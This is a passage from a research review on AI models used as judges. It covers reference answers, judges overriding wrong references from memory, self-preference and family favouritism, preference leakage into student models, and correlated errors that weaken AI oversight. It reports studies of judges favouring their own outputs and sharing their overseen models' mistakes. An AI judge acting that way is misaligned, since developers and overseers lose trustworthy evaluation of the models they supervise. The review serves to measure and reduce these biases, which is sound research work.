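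Without reference answers, Qwen3-4B scored 74.4% and Qwen3-235B, which has almost sixty times as many parameters, scored 80.2%. With reference answers, Qwen3-4B scored 92.0%. But more than half of the answers are to mathematics problems, which a strong enough model can solve without a reference. The improvement therefore comes mostly from not having to solve the problems, and longer reasoning could produce part of it.

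A judge may still need to reason when it has a reference answer. Yan and colleagues found that judges rejected correct answers for listing several values in a different order or leaving an algebraic expression unsimplified. They collected 1,000 harder cases on which five leading judges had split three to two. DeepSeek-V3 marked 79.7% of them correctly and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 86.6%, although the two had been within half a percentage point of each other on the ordinary cases. In the harder set, 71% of the answers are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 71%, only slightly below GPT-4o's 72.6%.

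Kumar and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, with judges up to Claude Opus 4.8. One of their analyses comes close to isolating the effect of missing information. Before scoring any results, they sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence lay. Showing the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by 21 points on average when the evidence lay entirely outside the answer, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely in the answer. If the source had merely made the judge more careful, the share should have risen in both cases.

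Kumar and colleagues also found that a more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source when chatbots had written the answers from retrieved passages. When both models had the source, a small model that only tests whether one statement follows from another found 92.7% of the errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 91.5%. The small model failed on summaries, which paraphrase heavily. The study compared different models rather than different lengths of reasoning, so its results are only indirect evidence about extra thinking.

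Grading criteria can supply missing knowledge too. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a paper on a set of long financial tasks, reports that giving an AI judge an expert's rubric raised the correlation between its grades and those of human experts from 0.204 to 0.627. A rubric lists what a good answer must contain, which a judge may not know even if it can follow every calculation. The comparison somewhat overstates the rubric's benefit, because someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for the judge without a rubric.

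### When the judge remembers a different answer

A reference helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, researchers replaced correct references with wrong ones and counted a verdict as right if it followed the reference. The judge was therefore supposed to accept an answer that matched the wrong reference and reject the correct answer. This scoring makes sense because a correct reference can also contradict a judge's memory, for example when a fact has changed since the judge's training.

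The researchers took up to 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, NQ-Open (general questions), PopQA (facts about people and things) and SciQ (science), and about 450 from FreshQA (facts that may change over time). They replaced each reference answer with either a random answer of the same type from the same dataset or a plausible wrong answer written by GPT-5. Each of 13 judges then graded two answers against both the true reference and the wrong one. One answer matched the true reference, and the other matched the wrong one.

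One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The reference answer had been changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, and the answer being graded matched it. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and the correct answer was Shere Khan, so it marked the graded answer as incorrect.

All 13 judges in the random-replacement test were right at least 92% of the time when given the true references. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy eight of them lost when a random wrong reference replaced the true one.

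| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

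The judges could compare an answer with a reference, since their accuracy hardly changed when the wrong reference was one they believed. Wrong references lowered accuracy more when they named a famous person than when they named an obscure one, and less for facts that change quickly. Plausible wrong references also lowered accuracy less than random ones. These results suggest that the judges were overriding the reference from memory, especially when it clashed strongly with what they had learned.

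Thinking models did better. On NQ-Open, the plain version of Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points, the thinking version lost 7.2, and GPT-5 lost only 2.8. The researchers conclude that more capable judges remain vulnerable. This is true of larger models without built-in reasoning, which did no better than smaller ones, but GPT-5 was only slightly vulnerable.

The thinking version of the small model, Qwen-3-4B, lost 40.0 points on SciQ, almost as many as the plain version, but it made a different mistake. The plain version accepted only 18% of the answers that matched the wrong reference, while the thinking version accepted 93%. However, the thinking version also accepted 76% of the true answers, which contradicted the reference, compared with 9% for the plain version. It accepted most answers that were supported by either the reference or its own knowledge.

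Asking GPT-4o, an older model, to reason before its verdict did not solve the problem. The loss from random wrong references grew on three of the four datasets, from 48.7 to 66.2 points on SciQ, and shrank only on PopQA. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in every case GPT-4o had argued from its own knowledge. A majority vote over several reasoned verdicts made little difference. Telling the judge to rely solely on the reference helped on all four datasets, but the judge still lost 22.5 points on NQ-Open. With plausible wrong references, however, reasoning reduced the loss on every dataset.

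These findings are compatible because prompting a model to reason differs from training it to reason. A judge's written reasoning can identify the reference as false, and it can also identify the task as only to compare answers with it. Training probably affects which of these decides the verdict. The two versions of Qwen-3-30B were trained separately, so comparing them doesn't show that the extra tokens themselves caused the improvement. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in many ways other than reasoning.

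It is also debatable whether overriding a wrong reference is a fault. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges detect a mistake in a reference, disregard the reference and grade the answer correctly, which is what most users would want. A judge that also reported the conflict would be more useful, but a test that scores only verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" gives no credit for that.

### Incomplete references

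Reference answers are often true but incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied short factual answers that had been labelled correct or incorrect by whether they agreed with a list of reference answers. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct. Some lists omitted a valid answer, and others were out of date.

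AI judges given only lists of reference answers repeated the mistakes in those lists. Feng and colleagues examined 26 correct answers that the existing labels counted as wrong. Judges that saw only the reference answers gave these 26 answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

Judges with references tend to be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an AI grader with human raters on answers to legal questions. The grader rejected an answer that the humans accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in only 0.9%. It sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required. Without a reference, judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit, according to work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) that Feng and colleagues cite.

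References cause more trouble when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for false sentences in news summaries. Given only the article, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769. Adding a correct human-written summary as a reference lowered this to 0.618, because the judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%. It apparently treated correct sentences as unsupported when the reference left out what they reported, even though it could check them against the article.

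For questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer helped more than a source passage. The same judge scored 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.645 with neither. Part of this advantage is mechanical, since a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88% against 85%).

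High agreement between a judge and human graders does not prove that the reference is good. *VADE* (2026) reports that an AI judge and human reviewers agreed on 96.7% of the individual points in answers to finance and law tasks, but on only 81.7% of whole answers, because one failed point fails the answer. The reviewers worked from the same reference analysis and evidence as the judge, so a mistake in that material could have misled both.

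### Judges with programs or search

When a program can check an answer, a judge that runs the program doesn't have to recall or estimate the result. Kumar and colleagues tested how much this kind of feedback helps a model revise its responses. Two small models wrote responses to instructions with checkable requirements, such as a minimum length, and met 84% of the requirements. After one revision based on a program's list of the failed requirements, they met 90%. When told to revise without the list, they met 87%.

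Feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had seen the responses but not the instructions, lowered it to 70%, and further rounds of judging and revising made the responses worse still. A judge that saw the user's request but not the specific requirements did nearly as much damage. Hiding the whole instruction is artificial, but a real judge can miss the requirements if they are in a system prompt that it doesn't receive.

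Programs that check answers by fixed rules also misjudge some types of answer. Yan and colleagues tested one on mathematical answers. It judged 85.6% of numerical answers correctly, but only 55.0% of multiple-choice answers and 51.6% of answers in words, which is close to guessing. GPT-4o, given the same reference answers, scored above 90% on all three types.

A judge can search for facts that no program can compute. Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, that accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise consults facts from Wikipedia. A language model writes search queries from the question and condenses the results into a short note. The model never sees the answer during the search, because a wrong answer could steer the search towards evidence that supports it. The judge then fills in a form about how the answer relates to the references and the note, and a program turns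 most of the form into a score.

Feng and colleagues compared FactForm with eight other graders on new answers, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with thinking on for all the AI judges. Their main measure, the balanced error, averages the credit a grader gives to wrong answers and the credit it withholds from correct ones. FactForm's balanced error was 0.077, against 0.112 for the best judge that had only the references. FactForm withheld much less credit from correct answers (0.082 against 0.198) but gave more to wrong ones (0.073 against 0.027). Both judges could think at length, so the difference must come from something other than thinking time.

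Most of FactForm's improvement came from the form and from letting the judge use its own knowledge when the references didn't settle the matter, since its balanced error was 0.087 even without the note from Wikipedia. Giving the ordinary judges the same note lowered their error by a little under 0.02. On answers that already matched their references, the simplest judge was more accurate than FactForm. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm's balanced error was no lower than that of the ordinary judges. FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer.

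A search can also supply bad evidence. Feng and colleagues found that a loosely worded note sometimes supported a wrong answer, and they warn that a falsehood planted on a web page could end up in the note. The relevance of the evidence matters more than its quantity. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole text but raised slightly more false alarms.

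An irrelevant document can make a judge look better informed than it is. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source for a different question, the share of errors it found rose from 61% to 76%, but false alarms also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge was flagging more text, and some of the flags happened to mark real errors. In their test of outdated technical standards, Shah and colleagues guard against this by scoring the reason a judge gives for each objection, since a judge can easily flag the right document for the wrong reason.

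## Tests for favouring own and related models' answers

If a judge lacks a fact, its own answers probably lack it too, so missing knowledge can do the most harm when a model grades its own work. Many systems depend on such grading. For example, a model may pick the best of its own attempts, or a company may use one model both to write training examples and to grade the model trained on them. The judge may also rate its own answers, or those of related models, higher than they deserve.

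Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If a model writes the better answer in 80% of comparisons, a fair judge should choose its answer 80% of the time, even if the judge is that model. A low rate doesn't prove fairness either. A weak model that chooses its own answers 30% of the time is overrating them if only 10% deserve to win.

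Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that the better a model recognised its own texts, the more it favoured them, which made recognition seem a natural explanation for the favouritism. But their measure compared a judge's scores for its own texts with its scores for other models' texts. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, point out that such a comparison can count a real difference in quality as bias.

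### Separating favouritism from quality

Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human ratings to allow for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained people rated every answer, and the same nine models rated the answers as well. In simplified form, the regression is

judge's score = a + b × (human score) + s × (own answer) + f × (relative's answer) + error.

The last two brackets equal 1 when the description fits and 0 otherwise. Each judge has its own a and b, since it may be more lenient than the humans or spread its scores differently. With those differences accounted for, s is the extra credit the judge gives its own answers. For example, if a is 0, b is 0.8 and s is 0.25, the judge gives an answer that the humans rate at 0.5 a score of 0.4 if another model wrote it, and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

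GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings would predict. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted, especially on faithfulness to a source text. The effects were small, but so were the differences between the models. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, and the self-preference was about as large as a 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

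The regression's accuracy depends on the human ratings. If people overlook some of what makes a strong model's answers good, the regression counts the difference as self-preference. The same happens if the judge has a preference that people don't share, such as for a certain layout, and its own answers satisfy it.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of three outside models in place of human raters. It measures self-preference as the share of comparisons that a judge awards to its own answers minus the share that the panel awards to them. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it awarded itself 52.3% of the wins. The panel awarded Qwen 54.5% and Llama awarded it 50.0%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself and Llama overrated its own answers. Without the panel, the difference between the two judges could have been mistaken for mild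 self-preference by Qwen. As a check on the panel, people compared 100 pairs of answers and agreed with it on 74.

A judge can score high on this measure because it lacks ability, not because it favours its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* concludes that larger models favour themselves less, because Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 percentage points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. However, a judge that guessed would award its own answers half of the wins. If the panel gave the smaller model 8% of the wins against a model with 70 billion parameters, guessing alone would produce a score of 42.

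### Preferring an answer that is wrong

Questions with checkable answers remove the need to estimate quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used the MATH500 mathematics problems, 1,000 questions from the MMLU knowledge test and the MBPP+ programming tasks. Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered the questions, then compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

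Their measure of harmful self-preference looks only at comparisons in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the other answer is right:

H = (number in which the judge prefers its own answer) / (number of such comparisons).

Chen and colleagues calculate H separately for each of the seven opponents and average the results.

For Qwen2.5-72B, H was 86% on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Across all comparisons, including those in which both answers were right or both wrong, it chose its own answer only 55% of the time on MATH500 and 52% on MMLU. Most of its preference for its own answers was still justified, because when exactly one answer was right and it chose its own, it was correct 97% of the time on MATH500 and 84% on MMLU.

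The 86% is less reliable than it looks because five of the seven rates it averages are probably based on only a handful of problems each. Those five rates are all exactly 100%, and they come from comparisons with the five weaker opponents, such as Mistral-7B and the 1-billion-parameter Llama, which seldom solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B fails. Against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the rates were 53% and 50%.

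On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one in 21% of cases when the correct answer came from GPT-4o, and in every case when it came from the 1-billion-parameter Llama. A weak model can pick the right option in a multiple-choice test for a bad reason, so a judge that marks down bad reasoning would produce the same pattern without favouring its own answers.

Chen and colleagues also found that H was generally higher for stronger models, most clearly on mathematics and MMLU, and they interpret this as overconfidence. But H tests each judge on the problems it got wrong itself, so the problems differ between judges. Those that a strong model gets wrong are presumably harder, and its wrong answers more convincing.

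### How much reasoning reduced the errors

Chen and colleagues then had five of the judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. In a third condition, they used five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are trained in long reasoning and have matching base models. The table shows H in percent.

| Base model | MATH500: no reasoning | MATH500: reasoning | MATH500: long-reasoning model | MMLU: no reasoning | MMLU: reasoning | MMLU: long-reasoning model |
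|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 29.5 | 22.8 | 15.3 | 48.1 | 41.2 | 40.2 |
| Llama 70B | 34.3 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 73.4 | 68.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.9 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 63.6 | 40.4 | 33.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 59.5 | 27.0 | 24.0 | 68.4 | 63.3 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 71.0 | 56.2 | 34.6 | 76.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 |

Averaged over the five rows, H on mathematics fell from 50% without reasoning to 29% with it and 22% for the long-reasoning models. On MMLU, it fell from 66% to 54% and then 49%. It fell most in programming, from 52% to 32% and then 11%. Qwen2.5-72B was not among the five judges, so the experiment doesn't show how much reasoning would have lowered its rates of 86% and 73%.

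The step from no reasoning to ordinary reasoning is the cleaner comparison, because the same model judges the same answers. On mathematics, ordinary reasoning used only about 100 to 240 tokens per verdict. In the step from ordinary to long reasoning, the models' training and the answers also differ. The long-reasoning models judged their own answers, which they had written after long reasoning and which contained different mistakes. A developer therefore can't tell from these figures how much an ordinary judge would gain from reasoning for as long.

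The improvement on MMLU may be smaller because some of the errors came from missing facts, which reasoning can't supply. It could also be smaller because the long-reasoning models reasoned less on MMLU, using about 400 to 500 tokens per verdict compared with 800 to 1,500 on mathematics.

A lower H does not always mean more correct verdicts, either. If a judge switches from preferring its own wrong answer to declaring a tie, H falls, but the judge still hasn't identified the right answer. In the condition without reasoning, Chen and colleagues also read the verdict from the first token, the shortcut that Villuri and colleagues tested. This should have caused few errors, because the prompt asked only for a label.

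### The same mistake from another author

Suppose the Hamburg chatbot learned that the fire broke out in 1848 instead of 1842. As a judge, it prefers its own answer to one that gives the correct date. This counts as harmful self-preference, but the chatbot would probably also prefer any other model's answer that said 1848, so its choice may come only from the factual error. In the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, judges did much worse at grading answers to questions they had got wrong, although other models had written most of the answers they graded.

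*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline that separates the two explanations. It compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference:

excess = P(judge prefers its own wrong answer) − P(judge prefers the similar model's wrong answer).

If a judge prefers its own wrong answers 70% of the time and a similar model's wrong answers 65% of the time, its excess preference for its own answers is 5 points. The other 65 points come from the difficulty of the questions, and the judge would make those errors even if it never graded its own answers.

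The baseline is also imperfect because the other model may have made a different mistake. If its answer wrongly dates the fire to 1851, a judge that has learned the wrong date of 1848 may reject that answer and accept its own because of the date. Some of the excess can therefore still come from the judge's factual error.

The same work also re-examined written reasoning and found that its benefit was inconsistent, since self-preference rose for Qwen models and on MMLU. This doesn't contradict the falls in H that Chen and colleagues measured, because reasoning can help a judge solve the problem, and so make fewer errors on all answers, without changing any favour it shows its own.

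Switching to a different judge will help if the first one was favouring its own answers, but not if both have learned the same mistake.

### Newer judges and hidden names

Self-preference also appears in models from 2026. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one.

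The main measure is the average rank an answer receives from the other seven judges minus the rank it receives from the model that wrote it. If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the score is 2. Because all the judges rank the same answer, its quality alone does not raise the score.

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight favoured their own. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 places, and Qwen3.8-27B the smallest, at 0.32. How often a judge prefers its own answer is a poor measure of this bias, because a judge can favour its own answer and still rank it low. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 19% of the time, but the other judges ranked its answers even lower.

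A model with excellent answers has little room to overrate them, so these scores are not a fair ranking of the judges. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.97, but the highest score it could have reached was about 1, because the other judges placed its answers second on average.

Other measures give different results for the same judge. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answer above 94% of competing answers but scored it 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other judges did. It marked strictly in general, so even the answers it ranked highest got low scores.

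Ansari and colleagues tested whether the judges were responding to names by repeating the rankings on 200 questions with every author labelled. Self-preference was 1.15 places with the labels, down from 1.24 without them. Hiding the names therefore removed none of the bias, and most of the favouritism can't depend on a label. Removing the list of grading criteria did not help either, as the judges still ranked their own answers 1.26 places higher on a sample of 100 questions.

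The study has no independent measure of which answers were medically better, because the physicians' review was incomplete. A judge may have different standards from the other seven and will tend to write answers that meet its own. Favouring those answers is a bias relative to the panel, but the panel could be wrong. The size of the effect also depends on the task. In simulated consultations with patients, the same judges favoured their own conversations by only 0.5 to 0.6 places.

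### Favouring relatives

If the judges were responding to style or learned standards, they should also favour answers from closely related models. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges ranked answers from their own model family, including their own answers, 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The study doesn't separate a judge's preference for its own answers from its preference for those of a sibling, meaning another model in its family. But if both published figures are plain averages, they imply that a judge ranked its own answers about 1.4 places higher than unrelated judges did, and its sibling's answers about 1.2 places higher. Most of the apparent self-preference would then be a preference for the family.

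Earlier results were mixed. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges gave extra credit to other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of comparison can make a judge look biased towards its own model family or hide such a bias. Judges from four open families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, compared answers from all four, in both orders, on 194 prompts. The obvious test, whether a judge favours its own family's answers more than it favours the others', mostly measures answer quality. Qwen's answers were the best in the set and Yi's were the worst, so on this test Qwen looks heavily biased, at 16.0 percentage points, and Yi looks unbiased, at −0.4.

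The better test compares different judges on the same family's answers. If P(j, c) is the average share of support that judge j gives to family c, the lift for family f is

lift = P(f, f) − (average of P(j, f) over the other three judges).

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, 7.6 points more than the 54.4% they got from the other judges. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, also 7.6 points more than the 42.1% they got from the others. The gap was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 points for Llama.

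Differences in quality do not seem to explain these lifts. Awuni and colleagues had people label some of the pairs without knowing which models wrote the answers. Adding those labels to the statistical model left the family effect almost unchanged. The check is limited because the two people whose labels they kept agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs.

Predictability statistically accounts for much of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities can be used to measure how predictable an answer is to a judge. Answers from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to it, per token, as answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for predictability, the coefficient for family fell by 61%. This suggests that a judge can favour a related model's answer without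 identifying which model wrote it. It does not prove that predictability causes the preference, since a common cause could make the text both predictable and attractive to the judge.

When one judge on a panel belonged to the same model family as one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel of all four families.

Models can also favour their own and related models' answers when they judge text about images. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 pictures and score their own and one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and each author's quality, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. All 12 still did so when the prompt included human-written reference captions. Some also favoured captions by related models, as LLaVA-1.5 did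 with other LLaVA models. Koyama and colleagues suspect that reused components and overlapping training data cause this.

### Judges that grade their own students

A judge can also be related to a model from another company if that model learned from the judge's answers. To study this, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, producing one student for each teacher. The teachers judged the students' answers against each other.

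To measure the leakage, Li and colleagues compare the win rate that a teacher gives its own student with the win rate that the other teacher gives the same student. Their formula simplifies to

leakage = (w_own − w_other) / (w_own + w_other),

averaged over the two students. If a teacher gives its student 60% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the leakage is 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, leakage averaged 23.6% for the GPT-4o–Gemini pair and 16.4% for the Llama–Gemini pair. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were 27.9% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, the only pair without Gemini, leakage was close to zero with both students. The formula only detects differences between two judges, so it would miss a preference that GPT-4o and Llama share.

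Li and colleagues also varied the teachers' share of the training data from 10% to 70%, with the rest made up of human-written text or answers from various other models. Leakage increased with the teachers' share, and they found no clear threshold below which it disappeared, so a developer can't assume that a small amount of a judge's writing in the training data is harmless.

The leakage weakened as the relationship became more distant. The table shows the results for students based on Mistral-7B, averaged over two benchmarks.

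| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge (same prompts) | 19.3% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge (new prompts) | 22.3% |
| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The two middle results are for "grandchildren" of the judge, students trained on the answers of a model that was itself trained on the judge's answers. Most of the judge's preference remained despite the extra step. A developer who knows which model wrote a student's training data may therefore still miss the connection to the judge if that model was trained on another model's answers.

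Leakage also depended on how the students learned. It was 5.2% when they trained only on which of two answers their teachers preferred, and much higher when they copied the teachers' text.

The judges favoured their own students' answers without seeming to recognise them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify those answers, they did about as well as guessing or worse. A small text classifier trained to tell which of three students wrote an answer was right 82% of the time, so the answers did contain recognisable traces. In another test, a model rewrote the answers while keeping their content. Removing distinctive style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting cut it to 9.8%.

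*Beyond the Surface* reports similar results for ordinary self-preference. When another model rewrote both answers in one attractive style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. Scores were also lower for versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same conversations (2.1 and 1.1 points) than for the developers' own chat versions (6.1 and 7.6). Making two models more alike reduces the favouritism between them, but it probably also makes their remaining mistakes more alike.

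### Values that reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tests whether that original model still influences the reward model's scores after this training.

In this method, a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible reply to a prompt, which ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least rewarded. Word lists from the psychology of language then show which kinds of value the highly ranked words express. Published reward models differed systematically in these values depending on their base model, and the main comparison was between Llama and Gemma.

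Published reward models also differ in their training data, so this alone doesn't show that the base model is responsible. The work offers two further kinds of evidence. One comes from the base models before any reward training. For a word y, the difference

log P_Llama(y) − log P_Gemma(y)

is positive when Llama finds the word more likely and negative when Gemma does. If Llama gives a word a probability of 4% and Gemma gives it 1%, the difference is log 4, or about 1.4. The work treats this difference as a reward score and finds the same pattern of values in it as in the finished reward models.

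The researchers also trained their own reward models on different base models while controlling the source and amount of preference data. The differences in values appeared again and persisted. Two teams that buy the same human preference data but start from different base models could therefore end up rewarding different answers.

This bias affects every answer the reward model scores, including those from an unrelated policy. But if the policy was built on the same base model as the reward model, it may already lean towards the values the reward model favours, and the scores would then give no sign of a problem.

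### Which effects researchers have tested against more reasoning

None of the studies of family preference varied how long the judges reasoned. Awuni and colleagues changed the judges' size and numerical precision, Ansari and colleagues changed the criteria, the visibility of names and the conversation length, and Koyama and colleagues changed whether the judges saw reference captions. If family preference comes from familiar style, a judge that reasons longer might look past the style, or might only find better arguments for the same choice. A useful test would run one judge on the same answers at several levels of reasoning effort and record how many tokens it used, since Kraishan found that the requested budget was a poor guide to actual token use.

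There is also no test of whether longer reasoning changes the values that reward models inherit. Such a test would need a reward model that writes a critique before scoring.

The evidence on self-preference in open-ended questions is indirect. *Beyond the Surface* compares three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, each judging its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B. The ordinary chat model overrated itself by 2.6 percentage points, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 4.8, and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, by 0.6. On 500 prompts, the gap between the first two is only 11 verdicts. QwQ's low figure is hard to interpret because the panel awarded it 92.4% of the wins, which left little room for overrating. The three models also had different training and wrote different answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

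Li and colleagues tested preference leakage more directly. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a student model related to GPT-4, such as the chatbot Vicuna. They measured error bias as the rate at which GPT-4 chose the student's answer when people preferred the other one, minus the rate at which it chose the other answer when people preferred the student's. A judge that erred equally often in both directions would score zero.

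GPT-4's measured bias was 17.8 without any remedy and 15.6 when it reasoned step by step. It was 18.3 with a changed prompt and 18.7 with paraphrased answers. The most successful method used a separate set of examples to estimate the bias and adjust the judge's scores. This lowered the figure to 7.3, a reduction nearly five times as large as the one from reasoning. GPT-4 is an old model and was only prompted to reason, so a current reasoning model might improve more.

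## Surveys of mistakes that different models share

Even a judge that doesn't favour related models helps only if it notices mistakes that the overseen model missed. Models from rival companies may have learned the same error, such as a wrong date, from the same web pages. Researchers measure how much models' mistakes overlap by giving many models the same questions and comparing which questions each model gets wrong.

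### Why raw agreement misleads

The share of questions on which two models match rises with their accuracy, even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. Two models with 50% accuracy would match on only 50%. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this:

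k = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match).

If the two 90% models actually match on 91% of questions, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A k of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore propose CAPA, a measure that compares the answers themselves and can also use the probability each model gives to each option. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, they give the same answer on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 52% of questions. If they actually give the same answer on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

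A mistake in the answer key looks the same as a mistake that models share. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions, two perfect models will both be marked wrong on those questions, and their measured errors will be perfectly correlated. This problem gets worse as models improve, because bad labels account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Two large surveys

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On Helm, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average pair did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some wrong options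 are more tempting than others, so unrelated people taking the test would probably also match more often than random choice predicts.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate of shared mistakes was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models had the same developer and 7.6 points higher when they had the same base architecture, with other characteristics held constant. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. Accurate models therefore tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them.

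Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes were, and question difficulty explained little of this. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Neither survey establishes a cause, and faulty answer keys could account for some of the trend.

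Shared mistakes also distort grading. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers as right or wrong without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. For all nine judges, a model's score rose with its similarity to the judge after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). This could happen without favouritism if the judge shares the other model's mistakes.

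Training on another model's labels is also less useful when the two models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues studied 12 pairs of a small supervisor and a larger student, and found that the student improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes.

### Nine judges worth about two

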